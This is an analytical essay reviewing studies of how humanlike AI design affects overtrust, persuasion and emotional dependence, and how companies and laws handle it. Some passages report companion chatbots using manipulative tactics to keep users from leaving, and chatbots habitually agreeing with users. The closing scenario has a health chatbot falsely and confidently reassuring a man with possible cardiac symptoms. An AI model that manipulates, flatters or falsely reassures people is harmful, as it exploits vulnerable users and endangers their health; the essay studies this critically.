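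Participants differed widely in how often they checked the chatbot's answers. Eighty-two consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but the chatbot's style made no reliable difference.

Other kinds of wording can reduce overtrust. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. People also talk this way, so making a chatbot sound more human does not always make users less careful.

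An AI's reasoning can mislead people even when the AI doesn't seem friendly. In a tutoring study, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI gave written reasoning for them, but not when it highlighted the relevant text. A plausible explanation of a wrong answer may be more dangerous than a pleasant voice, and an AI can give one through a text window as easily as through an avatar.

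### False statements from robots with different faces

The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* is the most direct test of looks. In two experiments, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with false details, supposedly from a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The researcher measured how much the false details misled people about what they had seen.

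The robot's appearance did not affect how much people believed it, even when the researcher drew attention to their trust in it. The thesis had predicted that people would believe almost-human robots less because such robots can make them uneasy. People seem able to dislike or distrust the source of a statement and still absorb it.

This is good evidence against a large effect of appearance on belief in false information, because the video shows what really happened. But participants read the statement rather than talking to the robot, and a picture attached to a document probably has less influence than a face that looks at the user while speaking. People may also remember a false detail but forget its source, in which case the robot's face would have little effect.

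### A whale, two celebrities and a text chatbot

In October 2026, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab reported in *Whale You Go Green?* an experiment with speaking avatars that did change people's choices. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five versions of the AI had the same facts about packaging and recycling, and conversations lasted at least five minutes.

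Before and after, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score was the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 4.

| Avatar | Extra low-packaging choices, compared with the text chatbot |
|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg | 0.60 |
| Beluga whale | 0.51 |
| Emma Watson | 0.50 |
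| Unnamed woman | 0.40 |

All four differences were statistically significant after adjustment for people's earlier choices and personal characteristics. The text chatbot had almost no effect compared with no conversation (0.002). The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison for the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary, anonymous persona and similar instructions. The other avatars also used different persuasive approaches. The whale, for instance, spoke about the damage to its own home.

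The avatars did not differ significantly from one another, so an AI evidently does not need to look human to influence people. With about 95 people in each group, though, the researchers could have missed a modest advantage for one avatar. When 287 participants returned about two months later, only the whale group still made significantly more low-packaging choices than people who had had no conversation, and its lead over the other avatars was not statistically significant. Some participants had had another session in between, so this result was not purely a lasting effect of the first conversation.

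Credibility ratings would not have predicted the main result. The unnamed woman and the text chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7 for credibility, yet people who talked to the woman changed their choices more than people who used the chatbot. A company that relied on questionnaires could therefore overlook an avatar's influence.

It is unclear which feature of the avatar version caused that influence, because people who used it saw a face, heard a voice and spoke aloud, while people who used the chatbot read and typed. Saying "I should buy refills" out loud may commit a person more than typing it, regardless of what is on the screen. Albrecht and colleagues found no significant difference between text, voice and an avatar in their future-self experiment, but their groups were much smaller and the text version also showed a portrait.

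The experiment measured influence on choices such as picking shampoo with less packaging, which is not a mistake, so it does not show whether people rely on AI when it is wrong. Participants did not buy anything, and they became no more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information. An avatar might also make false claims more persuasive, but to show this, researchers would have to have the avatar and the chatbot make the same false claims and compare how often each group corrected them.

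### Enjoyment and the sense of risk

Some decisions involve judging a risk rather than checking an answer, such as whether to reveal private information to a voice assistant at home. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human qualities had no direct link with lower perceived risk; the connection ran mainly through enjoyment.

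Andrew Chen, who led the research, suggests that people use their feelings as a shortcut because they cannot see how the technology works. That is plausible, but a survey cannot fully support the headline, because people who worry little about security may enjoy their assistants more for that reason. The survey also did not compare people's sense of risk with the actual security of their devices, so it cannot show that people trust them too much.

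A humanlike chatbot may affect people differently depending on how much they know about the subject. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 1,256 people to financial advice chatbots with different humanlike designs. Overall, people who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more, both emotionally and as a competent adviser, and this was associated with seeing less risk in its recommendations. Greater trust in the chatbot's competence accounted for the lower perceived risk among people with little financial knowledge, but those with more knowledge tended to see more risk when they found the chatbot more humanlike. A humanlike adviser may therefore be most reassuring to the people least able to spot bad financial advice. The study's ratings of perceived risk can't establish whether this reassurance is overtrust, because that depends on how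 risky the recommended investments really are.

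## Whether dependence on a chatbot requires a face or a voice

An investor can trust a chatbot's financial advice and still close the chat easily, which would be much harder for someone emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

If people become more attached to systems in which they perceive more of a mind, the four views lead to different predictions. If human detail makes people see more mind, a voice should create more attachment than text, and a lifelike face more than a voice alone. If users imagine most of the mind they perceive, text should create the most attachment, because it lets each user imagine the companion they would like best. If mismatches between appearance and behavior matter most, an avatar should strengthen attachment only while it behaves as its looks suggest. If language matters most, people should become about equally attached to a text window and an avatar when the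 conversation is the same. They should also be upset when a company changes the model, even if the screen looks the same.

Attachment may not depend on perceived mind. Smokers need cigarettes without believing that cigarettes have minds, and a user could likewise need a nightly conversation with a program she considers mindless.

### Four weeks of text or voice

In the largest experiment on this question, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal ones, and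 let the rest talk about whatever they liked. They analysed data from the 981 people who completed the study.

Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harmed other parts of life. The researchers analysed the results twice, once with only the final scores and once with the scores from every week. Both analyses adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. The table shows how far each voice group scored above or below the text group.

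| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, final scores | Engaging voice, final scores | Neutral voice, weekly scores | Engaging voice, weekly scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

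Fang and colleagues reported that both voices left people significantly less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text did, based on final scores. None of the differences was significant in the analysis of weekly scores. That analysis does not refute the final-score result, because it would understate a difference that appeared only near the end.

But the margins of error in the final-score analysis look too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. They match a sample of 4,905, which counts each of the 981 people once for each of five surveys, although each person has only one final score. With corrected margins, people who used the engaging voice would still be reliably less dependent than those who used text, but neither voice would have a reliable effect on loneliness. Hamada and Gu, who cite a later version of the paper, also say it found no significant effect of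 text or voice on loneliness or socialising.

The differences are small, at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and participants averaged only 1.45 for dependence after the first week. Few of them had become dependent, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have. It does count against the prediction that a voice makes the average user much more dependent than text does.

Text users' slightly higher dependence may have come from what the chatbot wrote. The researchers gave the two voices special instructions but left the text version with ChatGPT's default personality. Their classification software labelled 47% of the text version's replies as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also revealed more about themselves in text, perhaps because they could type in public without anyone overhearing.

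Fang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that text lets users imagine whatever voice or personality they find most comfortable. This applies the imagination view to dependence. But the researchers did not ask participants what they imagined, and the more empathetic replies could explain the result just as well.

### Time spent with the chatbot

In both analyses, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. In the final scores, an extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with about 0.11 points more dependence, as large as the engaging voice's advantage over text.

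The difference between the neutral voice and text also seemed to depend on how much people used the chatbot. The neutral voice was linked to slightly less problematic use than text, but this difference disappeared at about one standard deviation above average use. Heavier users of the neutral voice socialised less than equally heavy users of text. But neither pattern would be statistically reliable with the wider margins of error.

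The researchers randomised the interface and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and they averaged between 1 and 28 minutes a day. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both talked to ChatGPT for longer and felt lonelier because of the breakup. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign some people to half an hour a day and others to five minutes.

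The interface affected how long people used the chatbot, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper on the same trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report that among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no assigned topic.

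If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, comparing text and voice users with equal amounts of use leaves out the dependence that the voice causes through the extra time. The adjusted figures therefore do not give the voice's total effect. Hamada and Gu raised the same problem about comparing only equally personal conversations.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused this. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who took the longer break became less lonely, met more people in person and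 spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company, since 84% said they used it most often for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. An assistant without a face can apparently displace human contact just by being useful, even if no one becomes fond of it. Zhao and colleagues did not compare interfaces, so their study does not show whether a talking avatar would displace more contact or less.

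### Who chooses to speak aloud

Phang and colleagues ran automated checks on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from ordinary use in late 2024, looking for signs of emotion such as affection or requests for support. Most of these signs were between three and ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, but in the randomised trial they were generally more common in text.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that people normally choose how to use ChatGPT. Someone who wants to talk about her day may prefer to speak, while someone who wants a spreadsheet formula will type. When the researchers assigned the version instead, emotional conversations were no longer concentrated in the voice versions. The same self-selection could bias any comparison between users of a companion app with an avatar and users of a plain assistant.

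Phang and colleagues also examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them rarely or never showed a given sign of emotion, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. A trial that compares group averages could therefore miss serious harm that an interface does to one user in a hundred.

### Attachment to ChatGPT

Some people fall in love with ChatGPT, which most users know as a text window. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses the most popular posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. Many of the relationships began by accident, when people were using a chatbot for something practical. Some members wore wedding rings. Members reported feeling less lonely and having support whenever they wanted it, but they also described emotional dependence, and grief when an update changed their companion.

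This is good evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot whose maker gave it no face. It is weaker evidence that they become attached without any face at all, because pictures of users with their AI partners were among the most prominent posts in the community. At a wedding ceremony in Japan in October 2025, a 32-year-old woman waved her bouquet at a picture of her AI partner on a phone. The imagination view can explain why people want these pictures, since a user who has been imagining a partner may enjoy seeing him. But if a plain interface were ideal for attachment, it would be odd for so many of its most devoted users to add a face.

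Forums also attract people with unusually strong feelings, and members do not always write about their own relationships. Fabes (2026) used language models in *Me and My Bot* to sort 5,504 posts from eight communities for users of AI companions. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms were weighted towards relationships and attachment. Counting a community's members or posts therefore overstates how many people are attached.

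In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had been talking to, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and the company made the older model available again. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% showed emotional attachment, for example by giving GPT-4o a name or calling it a friend. The researcher concluded that OpenAI's decision to switch people over without giving them a choice drove the protest more than attachment alone did.

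Users who did grieve for GPT-4o complained about how GPT-5 talked. In reactions from several countries collected in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, people called GPT-5 "mechanical" and "rigid" and found it worse at following the context. People interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. One user quoted in Ingram's *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* said GPT-4o had helped them through depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

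The text window stayed much the same while the model changed, so these users were evidently attached to something in the replies, as the language view predicts. The update did not add or remove a face, so we can't tell from it whether a face would have made a difference to them.

A text companion can convey physical gestures, as a similar loss in China shows. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes a restaurant owner in Shandong who worked until nearly one in the morning and then wrote to an AI character called Ai Rui. His replies included gestures in brackets, such as hugging her from behind. On 15 July 2026, at least two large platforms removed user-created characters as new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. A month later she was still distracted by the loss, and at night she reread their conversations until she fell asleep. Her distress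 fits the definition of emotional dependence, and the written gestures had given her some of what an animated body might.

### Replika and its avatar

Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, gives each user's companion a visible, customisable avatar. Yet users mostly talk about things other than how their companions look, which suggests that a face is not the main cause of attachment. In reviews analysed in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, they praised Replika for listening, remembering earlier conversations and being there when friends were busy. Some found it creepy because it sounded and interacted so much like a person.

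The friendships also seem to develop gradually. Hamada and Gu summarise interviews with 18 people who had befriended their Replika. Most began out of curiosity and grew closer to it as they came to trust it and told it more about themselves. A first impression of an avatar is unlikely to explain this by itself. However, people may not know what attracted them, and few would tell an interviewer that they became attached because the avatar was good-looking.

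Linnea Laestadius and colleagues connected dependence on Replika to perceived feeling in an analysis of 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021. According to the summary in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), dependent users engaged in "role-taking", feeling that Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had to attend to. A user who thinks her companion will be lonely without her has an extra reason to stay. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who thought ChatGPT shared their emotions also scored slightly higher on dependence. Neither result proves that perceived feeling comes before dependence, since users who are already dependent might start to imagine that the chatbot needs them too.

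In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". A month later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used this as a natural experiment, comparing Reddit posts from before and after the change. The share of posts about mental health rose fivefold but remained small, going from 0.13% to 0.65%. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that negative posts were also more common for nearly a month, and that users who felt their companion had become someone else mourned it more. These comparisons are better evidence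 of cause than interviews are, because the company imposed the change on everyone at once.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to a loss of identity. They cite earlier research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by deep traits, such as morality and personality, and much less by surface ones. If that applies to AI companions, a user might accept a new hairstyle on her Replika more easily than colder replies. The app's developer could test this by changing the avatar without changing how the chatbot converses.

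A later version of this research, published in 2026, also covers the switch to GPT-5. Across the two events, the researchers analysed 54,861 posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 people in total. Hamada and Gu report that after both updates, people reacted more negatively, wrote about the change as a loss and demanded the old version back. One product came with an avatar and the other usually had none, so this kind of grief evidently does not require a face supplied by the company.

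The two events cannot show whether Replika's avatar made the grief worse, because the changes were different. Replika's companions began rejecting users' sexual advances, whereas GPT-5 mainly changed the chatbot's manner. The two products also attract different people. In another survey, De Freitas and colleagues found that 101 active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, but they recruited these users from Replika forums, where the most devoted users are likely to be. Equally devoted ChatGPT users might have given similar answers.

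### Having a picture and making one

A user who designs her companion's appearance gets both a picture to look at and the experience of making it. Brandt and Wang separated the two in a 2025 experiment, reported in *The Adaptation Paradox*, in which 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a chatbot that had no avatar, a ready-made animal avatar or an avatar they designed themselves.

People who created an avatar rated their rapport with the chatbot at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who picked a ready-made one. Ratings from people with no avatar fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The type of avatar made no significant difference to anthropomorphism, social presence or trust.

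A picture alone therefore did not improve rapport, and the ready-made animals may have reduced it slightly. Brandt and Wang think that creating something gives people a sense of ownership, much as people value furniture more when they assemble it themselves. They also found that people with ready-made avatars talked more about the AI as a system, which was associated with lower rapport. Choosing from a gallery may have reminded them that they were testing a product.

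This offers another way to interpret the pictures in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Making a portrait of an AI partner could deepen a user's attachment because of the effort and thought she puts into it, and writing a detailed personality for a text chatbot might do the same. But the experiment measured rapport after ten minutes rather than dependence, and each group had only about 54 people.

The experiment also compared a chatbot that kept a steady writing style with one that kept adjusting its style to match the user's. People found the steady version more humanlike and more satisfying. This suggests that a consistent character helps people feel close to a chatbot, which would help explain why a sudden change in GPT-4o's manner upset so many users.

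### Causes that have nothing to do with looks

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. It names constant availability, responsiveness and personalised memory as features that may encourage dependence. A chatbot can have all three whether it uses a text window or an avatar. The review also notes that researchers have not established dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

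Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Someone who gets little approval elsewhere might keep returning for it, whatever the chatbot looks like. In the four-week trial, the text version validated people's feelings in about 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one. The three versions ranked in the same order for empathy but not for dependence, which was lowest with the engaging voice. Warm replies alone therefore do not explain the trial's results.

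Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues, whose research is described in Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), found that companion chatbots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of conversations in which users said they were leaving. If users of such an app turn out to be more dependent than ChatGPT's users, the reason could be these tactics rather than the avatar.

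Users also differ before they open an app. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as people who want to be more social, have few friends offline or are going through a hard time. In the four-week trial, lonelier participants had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent at the end. An app with an attractive avatar could have lonelier and more dependent users simply because lonely people choose it.

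Researchers can rule out this last explanation by assigning people to interfaces at random. They can deal with the others by giving every interface the same memory, personality and way of saying goodbye. The four-week trial assigned people at random but did not fully match the interfaces on these features, and the comparison between Replika and ChatGPT does neither.

### What an animated companion might add

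Paying subscribers can already talk to xAI's animated Grok characters, which combine nearly all the features discussed so far. In January 2026, the hardware company Razer announced a companion that would appear as a small hologram on the user's desk.

The body itself could plausibly increase dependence. The experiment with the robot Kaspar suggests that a face makes a machine seem more able to feel, and the dependent users in Laestadius's study felt responsible for Replika's feelings. A companion that looks hurt when its user says goodnight may be harder to leave than one that types "I'll miss you". But a user who sees the same hurt expression every night may start to find it mechanical, as the mismatch view would predict.

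No independent study appears to have tested either possibility with these products. Hamada and Gu (November 2026) note that existing research on AI companions covers how users describe their relationships and react to updates, but does not isolate the effect of showing a body. Download figures and stories about devoted fans cannot fill this gap, because they do not show how attached the same people would have become to the same character in text.

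Some people become dependent on ChatGPT even though it has no face, so dependence does not require one. Adding a face could still make dependence more common, more severe or quicker to develop.

To test whether dependence on a chatbot requires a face or a voice, researchers could assign new users to groups that use the same character as text, as a voice, or as a voice with an animated body, and follow them for several months. A tool such as Deskmate could add the body without altering the voice. They would need to compare everyone in each group, without adjusting for how long people chose to talk, and look separately at the few who became most attached. They could then ask users to go without the character for a week and record how many were distressed and how many spent the time with other people.

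## Choosing how human an AI should look

Companies have to decide what their assistants look like without waiting for a trial like that. They have roughly four options, each of which reduces some harms and leaves others: an abstract form by default, an expressive character that is plainly not human, a realistic human, or whatever form each user chooses.

### Four policies

An abstract default might be a text window with a small emblem, or a circle that pulses during speech. The best argument for it is that a face doesn't make an answer more accurate, so any extra trust it brings is unearned. An abstract form also gives users fewer cues to age and gender, though they may still imagine both. Text works with a screen reader and on a slow connection, and the assistant can read its answers aloud to someone who struggles with print.

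This policy does not prevent harms that come from the AI's words. People have fallen in love with ChatGPT through a text window. The policy may also lead people to ignore good advice, because office workers in the Limerick experiment trusted the text version less than the human figures.

An expressive non-human character, such as the cartoon fox, makes it hard for a user to think a person is there. It also doesn't suggest a childhood or a home, so its answers are less likely to conflict with its looks. It is most useful in voice conversations, where users need to know whether the system is listening, working or stuck. The character can show this at a glance, for example by tilting its head, including to someone who is hard of hearing.

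A character that doesn't look human can still influence people. The beluga whale changed people's shopping choices about as much as the human avatars, and some children thought a silent chatbot was hungry or dead. A fox avatar that droops whenever its user says goodnight could be as hard to leave as an avatar of a woman who looks hurt.

A realistic human appearance makes most sense where the human form is useful. Someone rehearsing a job interview may want to practise holding eye contact, which they cannot do with a circle. A person whose first language is a sign language needs to see hands and a face, because facial expressions are part of the grammar. People who have never used a chatbot already know how to talk to a face. This policy therefore reduces exclusion and makes people less likely to ignore a system that could help them. It also leaves the most other harms in place: stereotypes,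 expectations that the software cannot meet, and trust that rises whether or not the answers are right.

Letting users choose an AI's form accommodates their different needs. Someone who finds eye contact tiring can turn the face off, and someone who reads lips can turn it on if the animation is accurate enough. Choice may also increase engagement, since people in Brandt and Wang's experiment had greater rapport with avatars they had designed themselves.

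That finding is also the main objection to the policy. A lonely user may build the companion she would find hardest to give up. A company could reduce this risk by offering a short menu of options instead of letting users design their own, but it would still have to pick a default, because many users never open the settings.

### What companies have offered

ChatGPT and Claude are close to the first policy, though only their visual design is abstract. ChatGPT's logo is an interlaced knot, Claude's is an orange starburst, and ChatGPT's voice mode has shown an animated blue orb where a face might be. Both assistants write fluently in the first person and can speak in humanlike voices. Other companies have gone much further toward humanlike design, as xAI did with its animated Grok characters.

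Microsoft has tried two of the other policies with its assistant, Copilot. In 2025 it released 40 animated faces for voice conversations. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes the faces as "intentionally stylized and not photorealistic". Users picked a face and a voice, so the feature combined a humanlike form with a limited choice. One suggested use was practising for an interview. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said users had reported feeling more comfortable talking to a face when using voice, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI experiment wants you to talk with digital portraits*.

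Microsoft used other safeguards for Portraits besides the drawing style. It limited the feature to some adults in Canada, the UK and the US, capped use per session and per day, and told users clearly that they were talking to an AI. A daily cap limits heavy use directly, whereas a less realistic face can reduce it only if realism was what kept people talking.

In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Mico, an optional animated character that reacted and changed colour during voice conversations. The company called it "expressive, customizable, and warm". It did not look human, and GeekWire called it a blob.

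By late 2026 Microsoft had retreated from both Mico and Portraits, though it kept Copilot's voice. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* explains that Mico would be removed from voice conversations in batches of accounts, starting in August 2026, and would continue only as a tutor in a feature called Learn Live. The same update retires Copilot Labs, the experimental programme through which Microsoft offered Portraits. Microsoft expects to offer early-access features through other programmes, but it doesn't name one for Portraits.

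Microsoft says it moved Mico because tutoring gives the character more to react to. GeekWire's explanation is that Microsoft had hoped warmth and personality would win users away from ChatGPT, and they did not. In March 2026 Microsoft put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot, and in July he told his staff that the product should focus on "real work". Neither explanation mentions harm to users, so the move is not evidence that animated characters cause overtrust or dependence.

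### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Two months before Mico appeared, Suleyman argued in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025) that companies should avoid building AI that convinces people it is conscious. He thinks such a system would have no inner life but would imitate one so well that users could not tell the difference. He mainly fears that many people would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, at the expense of humans and animals. He also expects more delusions and dependence.

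Suleyman lists eight ingredients of an AI that seems conscious: fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims of subjective experience, a sense of self, inner motivation, planning, and the freedom to act without approval. Appearance is not on the list, and he mentions it only in passing, noting that a system with a visual form could learn to recognise itself in a picture. On this account, a text-only system could seem conscious, while a photorealistic avatar that remembered nothing and claimed no feelings might not.

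Suleyman's proposals also mostly concern words and behaviour. He argues that an AI should always present itself as an AI and never claim to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy. He also suggests building in moments, perhaps required by law, that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits.

Mico does not break these rules simply by having a face, but it is less clear whether the rest of the product follows them. In the release that introduced Mico, Microsoft also gave Copilot long-term memory and promised that it would be empathetic. Fortune (2025) reports that Suleyman's team had worked on Copilot's humour and added pauses and inflection to its voice to make it sound more human. Given Schroeder and Epley's results on natural speech, that voice may suggest a mind more strongly than Mico did. If so, removing the character but keeping the voice would do little to weaken the impression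 of a mind.

Suleyman acknowledges that memory and planning make AI more useful and does not want to ban them. In an article published by IBM, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on AI ethics, says that developers can have good practical reasons for adding natural language, memory and empathy, but that together these features produce an AI that seems conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth agrees with Suleyman that companies should avoid building seemingly conscious AI, but Fortune reports that he considers it a design choice and rejects Suleyman's claim that it is inevitable. They disagree less than this suggests, because Suleyman also says that such AI will arise only if people engineer it. He calls it inevitable because he thinks anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will soon be able to build it. If he is right, restraint by large companies would protect their own customers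 but not people who use a small developer's companion app.

A deeper objection is that if a future system had feelings, training it never to mention them would remove one possible sign of them. Suleyman says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious and calls research on their possible welfare premature and dangerous. A narrower rule would address this objection by forbidding companies to invent feelings for commercial effect, while leaving researchers free to investigate whether a system has any.

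### Adjusting humanlikeness to the task

*Humanizing Machines* argues that designers should adjust how humanlike an AI is to suit what the system can do, what it is for, and the culture of its users, rather than simply make it as unhuman as possible. It divides humanlike cues into four kinds and, for each, gives an example of where it helps and where designers should reduce it.

| Kind of cue | Helpful in | Reduce in |
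|---|---|---|
| Perceptual, such as a face | Children's learning | Government services |
| Linguistic, such as a conversational tone | Education | Finance |
| Behavioural, such as following social norms | Social companions | Legal advice |
| Cognitive, such as visible reasoning or empathy | Mental health | Web search |

This scheme is useful because designers can set the four separately. An assistant could admit uncertainty and correct its own mistakes, as a good colleague would, without having a face or claiming to care. A policy about avatars applies only to the first row.

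The recommendations are less certain than they look in the table, because the researchers drew them from earlier literature and ran no experiments. Some also conflict. The paper recommends a friendly avatar for children's learning, but warns that highly realistic cues may exploit vulnerable users, including children. A simple cartoon tutor might not avoid this problem, because the reactions to emus and penguins in Jayathilake and Ma's review suggest that children treat cartoon characters as human too.

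*Humanizing Machines* also proposes that systems learn how humanlike each user wants them to be and let the user override the setting. This would suit an accountant who wants short answers, but for someone who wants more affection every week, it could produce the dependence that designers should be trying to prevent. The advice to "adjust it to its purpose" is good only if the purpose is the user's lasting interest, but the paper lists encouraging participation and simulating companionship among designers' purposes.

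Workers who would have to apply such advice say they have little guidance on how to do it. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held seven online focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. One engineer said it was hard to write guidelines for humanlike AI because nobody could define what being human means.

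The researchers identified six hazards in the discussions:

- extra work for the people who manage the systems
- misplaced trust
- fake content that people believe
- worse experiences for users and weaker human contact
- gaps in users' knowledge of AI
- the replacement of workers

Participants' worries about trust were mainly about fluent language and tone. Two of them described concerns that were not about avatars. A content manager said that a chatbot "just answers like a person", which makes it easy to use but also makes errors harder to notice. An engineer recalled a generated command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run, and thought the AI's human manner was misleading.

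A designer drew a distinction, missing from the four policies, between humanlike input and humanlike output. Her company's research had found much less demand for humanlike output than for humanlike input. People may want to ask a question in their own words without wanting the reply to sound like a friend's. A company could offer them a system that understands ordinary speech and replies plainly.

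These were opinions, and only four of the participants worked on training models. The groups met in October and November 2023, before most of the voices and avatars now on sale were released. The study is therefore better evidence of what workers worry about than of how often the hazards cause harm. Its main recommendation, that teams should name the particular feature that worries them instead of arguing over "humanlikeness" in general, still seems right.

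### What the law regulates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots' disclosure and conduct but not their appearance. It became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition lists "anthropomorphic features" as one way of meeting those needs, so the law can cover text-only companions as well as animated ones. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or productivity.

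If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must say clearly that it is not. Every operator also needs a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to an AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. Starting in July 2027, operators must report to the state every year. People harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

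Appearance could still affect when the first duty applies, because a lifelike woman on a video call is more likely to mislead a reasonable person than a cartoon fox. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to be cautious because users can sue. The simplest cautious approach is to give everyone the notice, whatever the avatar looks like.

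In September 2026, California added to these rules with a second law, SB 1119, which will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. These rules govern conduct and address long use more directly than a redesigned avatar would.

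The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a narrower duty. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The rule concerns disclosure, but a realistic avatar again makes it harder to argue that the user obviously knew. A separate article bans some manipulative techniques, whatever form the system takes.

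China's rules on humanlike interactive AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go furthest in regulating conduct. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that covered emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video, so it applied even to an AI without a face. The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and step in when they showed signs of dependence. It also barred services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. That provision comes closest to regulating an AI's identity, but a provider could break it just by using a relative's name and way of writing.

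Telling users that they are talking to an AI corrects the mistaken belief that a person is there, but it does little for people who, like some of ELIZA's users, feel close to a program they know is a program. Rules on how the AI behaves are more likely to help them.

### A health-advice chatbot under each policy

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a health chatbot that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs and that the tightness goes away when he rests. This can be a sign of heart disease. The chatbot wrongly replies that it knows how frightening this must be, that it is certain he has strained a muscle, and that he can talk to it whenever he is worried.

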